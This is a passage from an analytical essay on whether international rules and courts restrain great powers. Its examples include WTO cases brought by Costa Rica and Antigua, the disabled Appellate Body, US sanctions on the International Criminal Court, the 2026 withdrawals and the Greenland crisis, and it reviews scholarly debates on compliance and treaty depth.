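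The treaty is still not in force. Donald Trump's administration had welcomed it, but in January 2026, during a quarrel with European leaders over Greenland, Trump called it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY". The British legislation ran out of time in May. Doughty (2026), the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee in June that the US government must be content before Britain ratifies, and that Mauritius had received no money under the treaty. At a Commonwealth summit in early November, the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and his Mauritian counterpart, Navin Ramgoolam, committed to a joint plan by the end of December, according to allAfrica's *Navin Ramgoolam et Andy Burnham visent une feuille de route d'ici décembre* (2026). Burnham has spoken of a "recast" of the agreement, according to Le Mauricien's *Andy Burnham parle de Recast de l'accord sur Diego* (2026).

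In *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026), the Institute for Security Studies argues that Mauritius gave up its leverage by accommodating American security interests from the start. That may be true, but threatening the base would probably have achieved little. The opinion concerned Britain's duties, and Britain changed its position. The United States, the stronger of the two powers, had no claim to settle with Mauritius and could stop the deal by objecting to it. The institute sees one more opportunity for Mauritius in the British-American arrangements for the base, which expire in 2036.

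### The climate opinion

Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 330,000 people, led a campaign for an advisory opinion on climate change from the International Court of Justice. The idea came from 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific in 2019. The UN General Assembly requested the opinion without a vote in March 2023, and the court delivered it unanimously in July 2025.

The International Court of Justice advised that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. This duty comes from customary law as well as treaties, so the United States still has it after leaving the Paris Agreement. The court also rejected the view that countries may set whatever emissions targets they like under that agreement. A state that fails in these duties may owe compensation if the injured state can show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the failure and the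 damage. The island states had given up any such claim under the agreement's article on loss and damage, so the opinion improved their bargaining position on that subject.

Suing a large emitter would still be difficult. China and the United States do not accept compulsory jurisdiction. India does, but it excludes disputes with Commonwealth countries, including Vanuatu and Tuvalu. The opinion may put more pressure on governments through their own national courts. In 2019, before the opinion, the Dutch supreme court had ordered the government to cut emissions to a quarter below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. Judges in similar cases can now cite the world's highest court on what international law requires. This will work best against governments that already obey their own judges. It is too early to credit the opinion with any cut in emissions.

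### Underwear and gambling

Small states can sue a great power most easily over trade, because every member of the World Trade Organization accepts its dispute procedure by joining. A panel, usually of three people, hears the complaint, and until 2019 an Appellate Body heard appeals. If the loser does not comply, the winner may ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods.

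In 1995 the United States limited imports of cotton and synthetic underwear from Costa Rica. It had also asked several other exporters for limits, and some, including the Dominican Republic and El Salvador, negotiated quotas. Costa Rica complained to the new World Trade Organization. A panel found in November 1996 that the United States had not shown that the imports were seriously damaging its industry or threatening to do so. On appeal, Costa Rica also won its argument that the quota could not be backdated. The United States let the quota expire in March 1997, a month after the final ruling.

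The United States could comply easily because the quota was temporary and ending it did not require a vote in Congress. Workers in Costa Rica sewed many of the garments from cloth that American companies had cut, so the quota hurt those companies too. But the United States could have renewed the quota without much fear of Costa Rican tariffs. Concern for its reputation is the most likely additional reason it complied. The United States was bringing many complaints of its own, and it could hardly insist that Europe and Japan obey rulings while it ignored one.

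Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 that American laws shut out its online gambling companies. The Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that the United States had promised, apparently by accident, to open its market to foreign gambling services. The United States could still ban online betting to protect public morals, but it had not shown that it applied the ban equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. Congress did not change the law. In 2007 the United States announced that it would withdraw the promise, and negotiated compensation with the European Union, Japan and others, but not with Antigua.

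Antigua asked for the right to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, more than twice its national income. The United States proposed $500,000. In December 2007 arbitrators set the amount at $21 million, assuming that the United States would have complied by opening only horse-race betting.

Tariffs would have been nearly useless to Antigua. It bought about $180 million of American goods and services a year, roughly 0.01 per cent of American exports. If it had blocked $20 million of those imports and paid 10 per cent more for replacements, Antiguans would have lost $2 million a year, or more than $20 each. If American exporters had found other customers by cutting their prices by 1 per cent, they would have lost $200,000, less than a tenth of a cent for each American. When a small economy restricts trade with a large one in this way, it bears most of the loss itself, and the rest is too small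 for politicians in the larger country to notice.

The arbitrators therefore let Antigua suspend American intellectual property rights, for example by allowing local companies to sell American films without paying the owners. That would cost Antiguan consumers nothing and anger an industry with influence in Washington. Antigua received final permission in January 2013 but has never used it. It would have to keep the value of the copying below $21 million a year, which is difficult with films that anyone can download. American officials also warned that such copying would drive away investors, and Antigua depends heavily on American tourists.

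Brazil had the same kind of permission to retaliate, worth about $800 million in 2010, in a dispute over American cotton subsidies. Brazil was large enough for its threat to be credible, and just before it was due to retaliate, the United States agreed to pay $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers. The dispute ended in 2014, when the United States agreed to pay another $300 million.

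### How often states comply

Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams reported in 2004 that states had complied with 68 per cent of the International Court of Justice's judgments. Colter Paulson studied 14 of the court's final judgments delivered since 1987 and found no open defiance, though compliance was often slow or incomplete. William Davey found that losing members carried out about four in five rulings in the World Trade Organization's first decade.

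These figures depend heavily on what counts as compliance. Darren Hawkins and Wade Jacoby found that Latin American governments had complied fully with 6 per cent of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' judgments, partly with 83 per cent and not at all with 11 per cent. A scholar could fairly report a compliance rate of 6 per cent, or of 89 per cent if partial compliance is included.

Eric Posner and John Yoo used such figures in 2005 to argue that independent courts work badly. They thought that states obey arbitrators whom both sides choose for a single case, because those arbitrators look for a result that both will accept. Permanent judges may instead follow their own ideals or favour other states, and then the loser ignores them. They pointed to traditional arbitration's good record and the International Court of Justice's weaker one, especially in cases that one state had brought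 against another's wishes. Nicaragua's suit fits their argument well.

Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied the same year that governments keep creating independent courts, which would be odd if these courts did not serve their interests. Independent judges make a state's promises more credible because the state cannot tell them how to rule. Governments still keep some control through appointments, budgets and limits on jurisdiction. Helfer and Slaughter also objected to Posner and Yoo setting aside Europe's two main international courts, which are among the most successful independent ones, as products of Europe's unusual political unity.

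Raw compliance rates cannot settle this argument, because governments influence which disputes reach a judgment. Suppose a great power has 100 disputes with small states. It would obey a ruling in 14 of the 70 that matter greatly to it and 27 of the other 30.

| Disputes that reach judgment | High stakes | Low stakes | Rulings obeyed | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 70 | 30 | 41 of 100 | 41% |
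| Only those in which the great power consents | 5 | 30 | 28 of 35 | 80% |
| The same, after 20 easy cases are settled | 5 | 10 | 10 of 15 | 67% |

The great power is equally law-abiding in every row, but its freedom to refuse consent nearly doubles the apparent compliance rate, while out-of-court settlements bring it back down. The statistics in the International Court of Justice's handbook (2019) also leave out suits against states that had not consented and did not do so later. They therefore omit six of the nine Marshall Islands suits. The other three ended without an order to comply with.

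A small state's success can be overlooked when it comes through a settlement. Nauru, with about 10,000 people, sued Australia in 1989 over land ruined by phosphate mining. After the International Court of Justice ruled in 1992 that it could hear the case, Australia agreed to pay A$107 million, and the case ended without a final ruling to comply with.

A better test is whether a stronger state obeys after it has denied the court's jurisdiction and lost something valuable. Cameroon sued Nigeria in 1994, relying on both countries' general declarations, and won the disputed Bakassi peninsula in 2002. Nigeria had several times as many people and soldiers, and it first rejected the ruling. It withdrew its troops in 2006 and completed the handover in 2008, under an agreement witnessed by Britain, France, Germany and the United States. Posner and Yoo's theory would not predict this. But larger powers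 were watching Nigeria, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council that loses a case has no larger power above it.

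## How great powers ignore, block or leave the rules

A great power can refuse to obey a ruling against it, as China and the United States have done. It can also prevent a ruling, attack the court or leave the organization. The method matters to small states because some methods harm only the other side in one dispute, while others take a court or a rule away from every member.

### Six ways to escape a rule

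| Method | What the great power does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open violation | Breaks a rule that it admits applies to it | Germany invaded neutral Belgium on 4 August 1914, and its chancellor told parliament the same day that this broke international law |
| Reinterpretation | Keeps the rule but gives it a meaning that permits the conduct | In 2018 the United States put tariffs on steel under a security exception in trade law, and said no panel could question its reasons |
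| Disabling the body | Stops the court or committee that applies the rule from working | The United States has blocked all new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeals tribunal since 2017 |
| Punishing officials | Imposes costs on the people who apply the rule | The United States put sanctions on the president of the International Criminal Court in August 2026 |
| Changing the forum | Moves the subject to an organization where it has more influence | In 1986 the United States got patents onto the agenda of world trade talks, although the UN already had an agency for them |
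| Withdrawal | Ends its membership, and its future duties with it | Japan gave notice in March 1933 that it would leave the League of Nations, which had condemned its conduct in Manchuria |

These methods can reinforce one another. Norway and Switzerland challenged the American steel tariffs, and in December 2022 panels at the World Trade Organization rejected the American interpretation of the security exception. The United States appealed the next month to a tribunal that had no judges because it had blocked their appointment. The rulings therefore never took effect, and neither country could get permission to retaliate.

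Lligadas González (2026), in *Structural Rivalry, Hegemonic Contestation, and the Dynamic Resilience of International Law*, argues that the United States has recently gone beyond disengaging from institutions and is actively trying to undermine them. That describes the sanctions on the International Criminal Court well, but the campaign against the trade judges is about ten years old and has involved presidents of both parties.

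### The empty trade tribunal

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body should have seven judges, three of whom hear each appeal. Each judge serves a four-year term, renewable once. WTO members fill vacancies by consensus, so a single objection keeps a seat empty. Barack Obama's administration used this power in 2016 to deny a South Korean judge, Seung Wha Chang, a second term, and Donald Trump's administration blocked every appointment from 2017. By 11 December 2019 only one judge was left, too few to hear an appeal, and her term ended the following year. Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that Joe Biden's administration did not reverse the policy.

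The loss of the appeals tribunal has also weakened the panels below it. A panel's ruling becomes binding unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the loser appeals, however, the ruling has no force until the appeal is over. Because the tribunal is empty, the loser can block a ruling indefinitely this way, which trade lawyers call "appealing into the void."

On 24 February 2026, the United States blocked a proposal from 130 members to start filling the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body, the 95th time it had done so. Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that the United States also appealed to the empty body against a ruling on its own clean-energy tax credits. By 24 November, the proposal had the backing of 132 of the WTO's 166 members, and the United States had blocked it for the 102nd time, according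 to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

The United States says the judges created rights and obligations that members had never accepted, and it counts 56 examples between 2000 and 2019. Other governments shared some of its complaints, including that the judges often missed their 90-day deadline. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted a decision that would have restated the limits on the judges' powers. The United States rejected it, saying the judges had ignored the same limits before. In April 2026 it told the other members that its fundamental concerns were still unaddressed, according to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026).

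The consensus rule can protect weak members, but here it let the strongest one shut down a court that four fifths of the membership wanted. Weaker countries have also taken advantage of the shutdown. The European Union won a case against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore, and in December 2022 Indonesia too blocked the ruling by appealing to the court that could no longer hear cases.

In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. World Trade Organization rules already let two governments send a dispute to arbitration, and participants promise in advance to use this procedure for appeals instead of the organization's empty Appellate Body. Three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear each case. Arbitrators issued the first award in December 2022, in a dispute about Colombian duties on frozen chips from Belgium, Germany and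 the Netherlands. More than 50 members now take part, counting the EU's 27 countries separately.

The arrangement restores binding appeals among its participants, which include small states such as Iceland, Singapore and Costa Rica. The United States has not joined. If Costa Rica brought its underwear complaint today and won before a panel, the United States could keep the quota by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

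In November 2026 Brazil asked for a WTO panel on American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on its goods. The United States objected, but this only delays the panel until Brazil asks again, because a second request succeeds unless every member opposes it. If Brazil wins the case, the United States can still block the ruling by appealing. The EU changed its own law in 2021 so that it can retaliate against a country that blocks a ruling this way. A small economy could pass the same law, but its tariffs would do the United States as little harm as Antigua's would have.

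### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The United States and the International Criminal Court disagree about whom the court may try. The United States wants the court to try only nationals of the court's member countries, not nationals of other countries accused of crimes on a member's territory, as van den Berg (2026) reports in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*.

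The United States argues that a treaty cannot bind a country that never joined it. The court's defenders answer that the treaty gives the United States no duties. They say that any country may try a foreigner who commits a crime on its soil, so it may also let an international court do so. This answer is convincing for an ordinary soldier, but less so for a serving president or prime minister, whom customary law protects from other countries' courts. Several diplomats from member countries have said privately that the rules on such leaders could be clarified.

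Trump's first administration put sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Fatou Bensouda, and one of her colleagues in 2020, during an investigation that included alleged torture by Americans in Afghanistan. Biden lifted the sanctions in 2021. Later that year a new prosecutor announced that he would concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State instead. In November 2024 the court's judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Trump signed a new sanctions order in February 2025.

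At first the sanctions applied to individuals. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, described losing his accounts with Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal and the use of most bank cards, although he lives and works in the European Union. In August 2026 the United States also sanctioned the court's Japanese president, Tomoko Akane, and a Senegalese trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye, according to AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026). *Rubio Vows to Dismantle the ICC Brick by Brick* (2026) describes the "whole-of-government" campaign to dismantle the court that the United States had announced by then.

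On 9 October 2026 the United States put the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself on its sanctions list. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ..." as quoted in Lee's *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026). Americans can no longer do business with the court without a licence. One licence allows the activities needed to keep the court running until 7 April 2027, and others cover information technology, staff pensions and detainees, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). Foreign banks may also refuse to serve the court because they depend on access to dollars.

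The State Department said the 180 days would give members time to show "meaningful progress" on its concerns. Members could not meet its main demand by then even if they all wanted to, because an amendment to the court's jurisdiction takes effect a year after seven eighths of the members (110 of the present 125) ratify it. They could offer informal assurances sooner, perhaps about which cases the prosecutor will pursue, but a prosecutor who followed them would no longer be independent.

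On 7 December the ICC's member states unanimously set terms for diplomatic contacts with the United States, as van den Berg reports in *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026). They have few other defences against the sanctions. The EU has a "blocking statute" that can forbid European companies from obeying certain foreign sanctions, and Belgium and Slovenia have called for its use. When the EU used it to protect trade with Iran in 2018, the French oil company Total left Iran anyway, because it had more to lose in the United States.

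American courts may be more useful. Three of the sanctioned judges are suing the US government, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*, and in July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing the order against two American human rights advocates. These cases create the domestic pressure that Nicaragua hoped for, but they depend on American law, which the International Criminal Court's members cannot change.

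The sanctions had not closed the court by December 2026. It has held Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president, since March 2025, when the Philippine government arrested him and sent him to The Hague. The court has a weaker country's former leader in custody, but its judges face penalties for issuing warrants against the leaders of a great power's ally.

### The withdrawals of January 2026

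On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them within the United Nations. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), followed a review he had ordered in February 2025. Rubio called the bodies redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or contrary to American interests. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that reviews of further bodies were continuing.

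The break is smaller than the number suggests. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, and only a handful of these are on the list, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*. They include the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Most of the other non-UN bodies on the list are forums, funds or coalitions. Some of the UN bodies, such as the United Nations University, have no member states, so no state can leave them.

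The memorandum defines withdrawal from a UN body as ending American participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". The government can stop sending delegates and voluntary payments at once, but the Charter obliges it to pay its share of the UN's regular budget. A member that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly.

Leaving a treaty takes longer. The most important one on the list is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the US Senate approved in 1992 and which is the basis for the Paris Agreement. Withdrawal takes effect one year after a party gives notice, so under the January order the United States could not leave before January 2027. The US Constitution sets out how to make treaties but not how to end them, and the Supreme Court declined to settle the question in 1979, when Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan. Lawyers also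 disagree about whether a later president could rejoin the climate convention without another Senate vote.

The largest departures that took effect in 2026 had been decided earlier. The United States left the World Health Organization on 22 January and the Paris Agreement five days later, each a year after giving notice. Its exit from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, takes effect on 31 December. In 1948, when Congress reserved the right to leave the health organization, it also required the United States, if it left, to pay what it owed for that financial year. The United States left with about $260 million in dues unpaid, which the organization had no way to collect.

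According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the United States mostly left bodies in which it had less influence. It stayed in the UN, where it has a veto, and the World Bank, where it has the most votes. So the rules that give a great power privileges help to keep it inside, but they bind it less than other rules do.

### How often states leave organizations

Withdrawals from international organizations attract attention partly because they are rare. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recorded nearly 500 exits, of which 387 were withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year among 198 countries. Most of the rest were forced suspensions. An earlier study by the same scholars counted 188 withdrawals from 1945 to 2014, fewer than three a year. Countries also rarely leave treaties. The United Nations Treaty Series records 74,255 ratifications of multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010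 and only 572 unilateral exits, about one for every 130 ratifications.

States whose power was declining were more likely to leave international organizations. They have a reason to demand changes soon, because their threats will be less effective later, whereas a rising state can wait. Nationalist and populist governments were not systematically more likely to leave, and neither were members of organizations with strong enforcement powers.

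Governments often threaten to leave institutions just to win changes, and by some calculations they carry out only about 10 per cent of these threats. In 2018 Trump said the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, whose rates made it cheap to send parcels from China to America. The members agreed to change the rates, and the United States stayed.

About half of the states that leave an international organization later rejoin it. The Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization around 1949. The WHO had no procedure for withdrawal and listed them as inactive. They returned in the mid-1950s, and in 1958 a Soviet health official proposed the campaign that eventually eradicated smallpox. The United States left UNESCO twice and returned twice before its latest withdrawal.

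A powerful state's exit makes others more likely to follow. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left over the next five years, including Lithuania and New Zealand. They may have left because Britain did, or because they shared its complaints. But organizations usually survive withdrawals. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that withdrawals are generally linked to an organization's death, although the departure of founding members raises the risk.

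When a great power leaves, the remaining members may even find it easier to agree. In May 2025, after the United States had given notice that it would leave the World Health Organization, the organization's members adopted a treaty on preparing for pandemics. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think this might not have been possible if the United States had taken part. But the members postponed the hardest question, how countries would share dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them. The organization also had to cut its planned budget by about a fifth.

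These statistics give every exit the same weight, which seriously limits their use for studying binding. Leaving the lead and zinc group counts as much as leaving the World Health Organization, and blocking judges or withholding dues does not count at all. The *ExitUS Dataset* uses a broader definition that includes agreements as well as organizations, and it records more than 160 cases since 1945 in which the United States withdrew its support, or roughly two a year. Low rates of withdrawal across all states are therefore a poor guide to how the strongest one behaves.

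### Denmark, the United States and Greenland

Greenland's 57,000 people run most of their own affairs, but the island belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark. On 7 January 2025, President-elect Trump refused to rule out military or economic coercion to get it. This is a hard case for the idea that rules can bind great powers, because the rules were very clear. NATO members promise in their founding treaty to settle their disputes peacefully and not to threaten force. The United States had also declared in 1916 that it would not object to Denmark extending its interests to the whole of Greenland.

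The United States could station troops in Greenland without owning it, because a 1951 agreement with Denmark allows it to run bases there. It had thousands of troops on the island during the Cold War but only about 150, at a single base, by 2025. Trump said that leases were not enough and that a country defends what it owns.

In 2025 Denmark committed about 42 billion kroner (more than $6 billion) to Arctic defence in response to the American complaint that it neglected the region, but this did not satisfy Trump. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, which made the threat to Greenland seem more serious. Two days later Stephen Miller, Trump's deputy chief of staff, argued much as the Athenians had at Melos, saying on television that the world was governed by strength and that nobody would fight the United States over Greenland.

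Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, warned that an American attack on a NATO member would end the alliance. Several European countries sent small groups of soldiers to Greenland for a Danish-led exercise. The soldiers could not have stopped an invasion, but an invader would have had to confront troops from several allies. On 17 January Trump announced tariffs on Denmark and seven other countries that had sent troops or staff. The tariffs would start at 10 per cent on 1 February, rise to 25 per cent on 1 June and last until the countries agreed to the sale of Greenland.

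The tariffs turned a dispute with Denmark into one with the European Union. Alone, Denmark would have been in Antigua's position, but EU members have a common trade policy, so any response would apply across a market of about 450 million people. The EU had already listed €93 billion of American goods on which it could impose tariffs. It also considered using its anti-coercion law, which would let it restrict American services and investment. Members can activate that law by qualified majority, so no single government could block its use. The European Parliament suspended work on a trade deal with the United States.

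On 20 January the main index of American shares fell by about 2 per cent, its worst day in three months, and the dollar and US government bonds also fell. The next day Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he would not use force. A few hours later, after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, he announced a "framework" for a future agreement and dropped the tariffs. The framework's text stayed secret. Danish and Greenlandic leaders insisted that Rutte could not negotiate about sovereignty on their behalf. American, Danish and Greenlandic officials began talks later that month.

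It is hard to say how much each kind of pressure contributed. In his speech, Trump blamed the fall in share prices on the dispute, but a sharp fall in Japanese government bond prices had also unsettled investors that day. Some Republicans in Congress disliked the tariffs, and in a poll that month about one in six Americans approved of the effort to acquire Greenland. No one outside the White House knows whether Trump would have used force.

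NATO could not have acted against the United States, because it decides by consensus and has no rule for expelling a member. But the law gave the allies a simple position they could all defend, that Greenland's future was a matter for Denmark and Greenland. The 1951 agreement also helped, because it let Trump seek more bases without taking the territory. European integration, which Danish voters had accepted for other reasons half a century earlier, probably mattered most because it made a shared economic response possible.

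The United States still lost some trust over the threat. In December 2025, before the worst of the crisis, Denmark's military intelligence service had warned in its annual assessment that the United States no longer ruled out military force, even against allies. A promise of restraint is worth less to a small state that must plan for a possible attack by its protector.

### Whether the rules can run without the strongest state

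Some observers conclude from this record that international institutions stop binding great powers once the strongest state no longer wants them to. They argue that the trade tribunal and the criminal court had power only while the United States tolerated them. They also argue that no one else can take over its role, because maintaining an order takes money and sometimes lives, and smaller powers will not make those sacrifices to protect one another.

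In the Gulf Times' *Middle powers in face of new world disorder* (2026), the historian Rory Miller argues that most middle powers struggle to provide even for their own security, so their neighbours do not believe promises to protect the whole region. A would-be leader also finds it politically difficult to prioritise others' security alongside its own, and its neighbours will not give up their interests for a leader that cannot bear the costs. Each country then makes the arrangements that suit it, and nobody leads. This is Olson's problem again, but without a large ally that gains enough to pay for the region's security alone.

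Miller writes about regional security, where one failure can be fatal. Trade rules are easier to maintain, and Kahler (2026) makes the opposing case in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*. He expects any restored or new order to come from cooperation among middle powers, from regional institutions, or from networks of officials, companies and private organizations, though he does not promise that one will emerge. He also thinks worldwide bodies had serious faults before the great powers turned against them, above all the deadlock that follows when so many governments must agree.

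Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the Davos meeting in January 2026 that the old order was not coming back. He urged middle powers to form different coalitions for different problems instead of each bargaining alone with a great power. In *A Path For Middle Powers and a Rules-Based International Order*, Ambos and Scheybani (2026) reach a similar conclusion from power politics. They argue that states with limited power need international law because they have fewer alternatives.

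The best precedent for going ahead without a great power is the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that the United States negotiated with 11 other countries, including Singapore, Brunei and New Zealand. Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017, and the other 11 continued without it. They suspended 22 provisions, many of them rules on patents and copyright that the United States had wanted, which made the agreement somewhat more favourable to the smaller members. The revised agreement took effect at the end of 2018, and Britain joined in 2024.

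But neither the agreement nor the substitute for the trade tribunal restrains American tariffs. How much this matters to a country depends on how much it exports to the United States. Norway sends less than a twentieth of its goods exports there, so rules among the other countries can protect nearly all its trade. Canada sends about three quarters. It can find customers elsewhere over time, but for now the rules it can maintain with other middle powers cover only the remaining quarter.

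## Whether the rules themselves restrain great powers

A rule restrains a great power only if that power would have acted differently without it. A power that breaks a rule or withdraws from it was plainly not restrained, but compliance is harder to interpret because nobody can observe what the power would have done without the rule. In November 1969, Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which his advisers thought had little military use. The treaty banning these weapons opened for signature in 1972, and the United States joined in 1975, so the treaty can't explain the earlier decision.

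### Mearsheimer's case against institutions

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argued that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior". He assumed that no authority stands above states, that each state has some means of attacking others, that none can be certain what the others intend, that states want above all to survive, and that they think strategically about how to do so.

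Mearsheimer concluded that states fear one another and try to gain power relative to the rest. They hesitate to cooperate because a partner might cheat or, as Grieco had argued, gain more from the deal. They still cooperate, but the strongest states write the rules to keep or increase their share of power. Institutions therefore mostly reflect the distribution of power, and power rather than institutions explains what states do. On this view, the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union kept the peace in Cold War Europe, and the United States used NATO to manage its side of that balance.

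Keohane and Martin accepted the assumptions about anarchy and self-interest, and agreed that states cooperate only where they have common interests. They disagreed with three of the later steps in the argument.

First, institutions can reduce uncertainty by providing reliable information. If states plan for the worst because they cannot know one another's intentions, this information is valuable to them in military matters as much as in trade. For example, a government that is allowed to inspect its rival's missile sites does not have to arm against missiles that its rival might not have.

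Keohane and Martin also thought that Mearsheimer exaggerated the fear of unequal gains. This fear is strongest between two rivals with little to gain from each other. When many states are involved, a government that refuses a good deal may leave the gains to a third country. Institutions can also reduce the fear, for example by publishing what each ally spends on its forces.

The last disagreement is about whether institutions themselves change what states do. Keohane and Martin granted that powerful states create institutions to suit themselves, but claimed that an institution still makes a difference once power and interests are held constant. They asked why governments would otherwise spend money and reputation on it. Mearsheimer answered that American leaders disliked realism and preferred a more comforting theory. That answer is hard to reconcile with the realist assumption that states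 calculate carefully.

A great power's spending on an international organization suggests that it expects the organization to have some effect. This is a good argument against the claim that institutions do nothing, but it gives small states little comfort because it doesn't show that the great power expects to be restrained. A great power may pay for an organization precisely because it helps to control the other members.

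Keohane and Martin admitted that the effect of institutions is hard to isolate, since institutions tend to change along with power and interests. They suggested looking for times when power shifted quickly and the institution stayed the same. Some of their best evidence came from Ronald Mitchell's research on oil tankers, which found that compliance depended on how governments had written the rules. Limits on how much oil a ship could discharge at sea were hard to police, but rules about a ship's tanks, which inspectors could check in port, greatly reduced deliberate discharges. However, no great power had to give up anything it badly wanted in this case.

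### Rules that ask for little

In the early 1990s, a group of scholars led by the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes reported that states generally keep their treaties, even when nobody punishes violations. They blamed most failures on vague wording or a lack of money and staff. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the finding but questioned its significance, because governments choose which treaties to write and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

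Downs and his co-authors compared judging treaties by their compliance rates to a school board cutting an orchestra's rehearsals and then counting the wrong notes at its concerts. The board may find no more mistakes than before, but only because the orchestra has switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. Compliance rates are similarly uninformative unless one knows how difficult the treaty was to comply with. The authors called this the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

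Their model of a tariff agreement shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariffs again. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent. The largest cut the two can sustain, about 37 per cent, requires each to threaten never to cooperate again if the other cheats.

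The nuclear agreements of the Cold War fit the argument that great powers obey rules that require little change in their behaviour. The first, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly what each superpower already had or was building. The second, in 1979, would have let the total number of weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. These limits were close to what each side already planned, so neither needed much persuading to obey them. The great powers had agreed to deeper cuts in the naval treaty they negotiated in Washington in 1921–22, and they cheated more. Japan broke its limits seriously and often secretly. Two American aircraft carriers each weighed nearly 36,000 tons, although the treaty allowed 33,000.

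There are exceptions to the view that deep agreements need enforcement. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range missiles, with no outside body to enforce the agreement. Downs and colleagues thought this case hard to interpret because the Soviet system was about to collapse. They also treated the 1987 Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as shallow, since most of the early reductions came before governments had ratified it. Governments later strengthened the protocol until it phased out the main chemicals. But it restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, so its later success is consistent with the view that deep agreements need enforcement.

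The rules small states most want would make a great power give something up, and enforcing those rules takes the heaviest punishment. A small state's own retaliation is usually too weak, as Antigua found. Downs and his co-authors cited the World Trade Organization's then-new court as a case of governments strengthening enforcement because they wanted deeper cooperation. Their reasoning suggests that deep trade commitments will weaken now that the United States has disabled appeals.

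A shallow rule can become deep, however, if a government accepts a limit that requires no change in its behavior and later wants to do what it promised not to do. Kelley used such a change in incentives, the American penalties on members of the International Criminal Court, to separate the effect of joining a treaty from countries' reasons for joining.

### The dispute over Article VIII

The most thorough attempt to test whether rules themselves restrain states concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter. Countries that accept it promise, among other things, not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions such as imports, though a government short of dollars may badly want to restrict them. The article is convenient to study because members choose when to accept it, and the Fund doesn't directly reward acceptance or punish refusal.

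In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted the IMF's Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than otherwise similar countries that had not. Simmons argued that the promise made backsliding more damaging to a government, because investors would notice the broken promise.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined Simmons's data, which covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. In the years after acceptance, governments restricted payments about 26 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for countries that had not accepted. But the change had begun earlier. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before they did so. The Fund usually urged members to remove their restrictions first and only then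 to make the promise. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screened countries, admitting those that had already changed.

Some of the reasons for that change, such as a finance minister's conversion to free markets, do not appear in any dataset. Von Stein used a statistical model that estimates such hidden influences from the relationship between signing and later conduct. With this correction, the promise reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and had almost no effect after that.

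Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen its signatories and constrain them. If breaking a promise has serious consequences, only governments that expect to keep it will make it, and the same consequences will discourage them from breaking it when keeping it becomes difficult. A government might also lift its restrictions early because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty is partly responsible for the earlier change. Von Stein had anticipated this point and noted that restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after signing, which would be surprising if governments were protecting their reputations.

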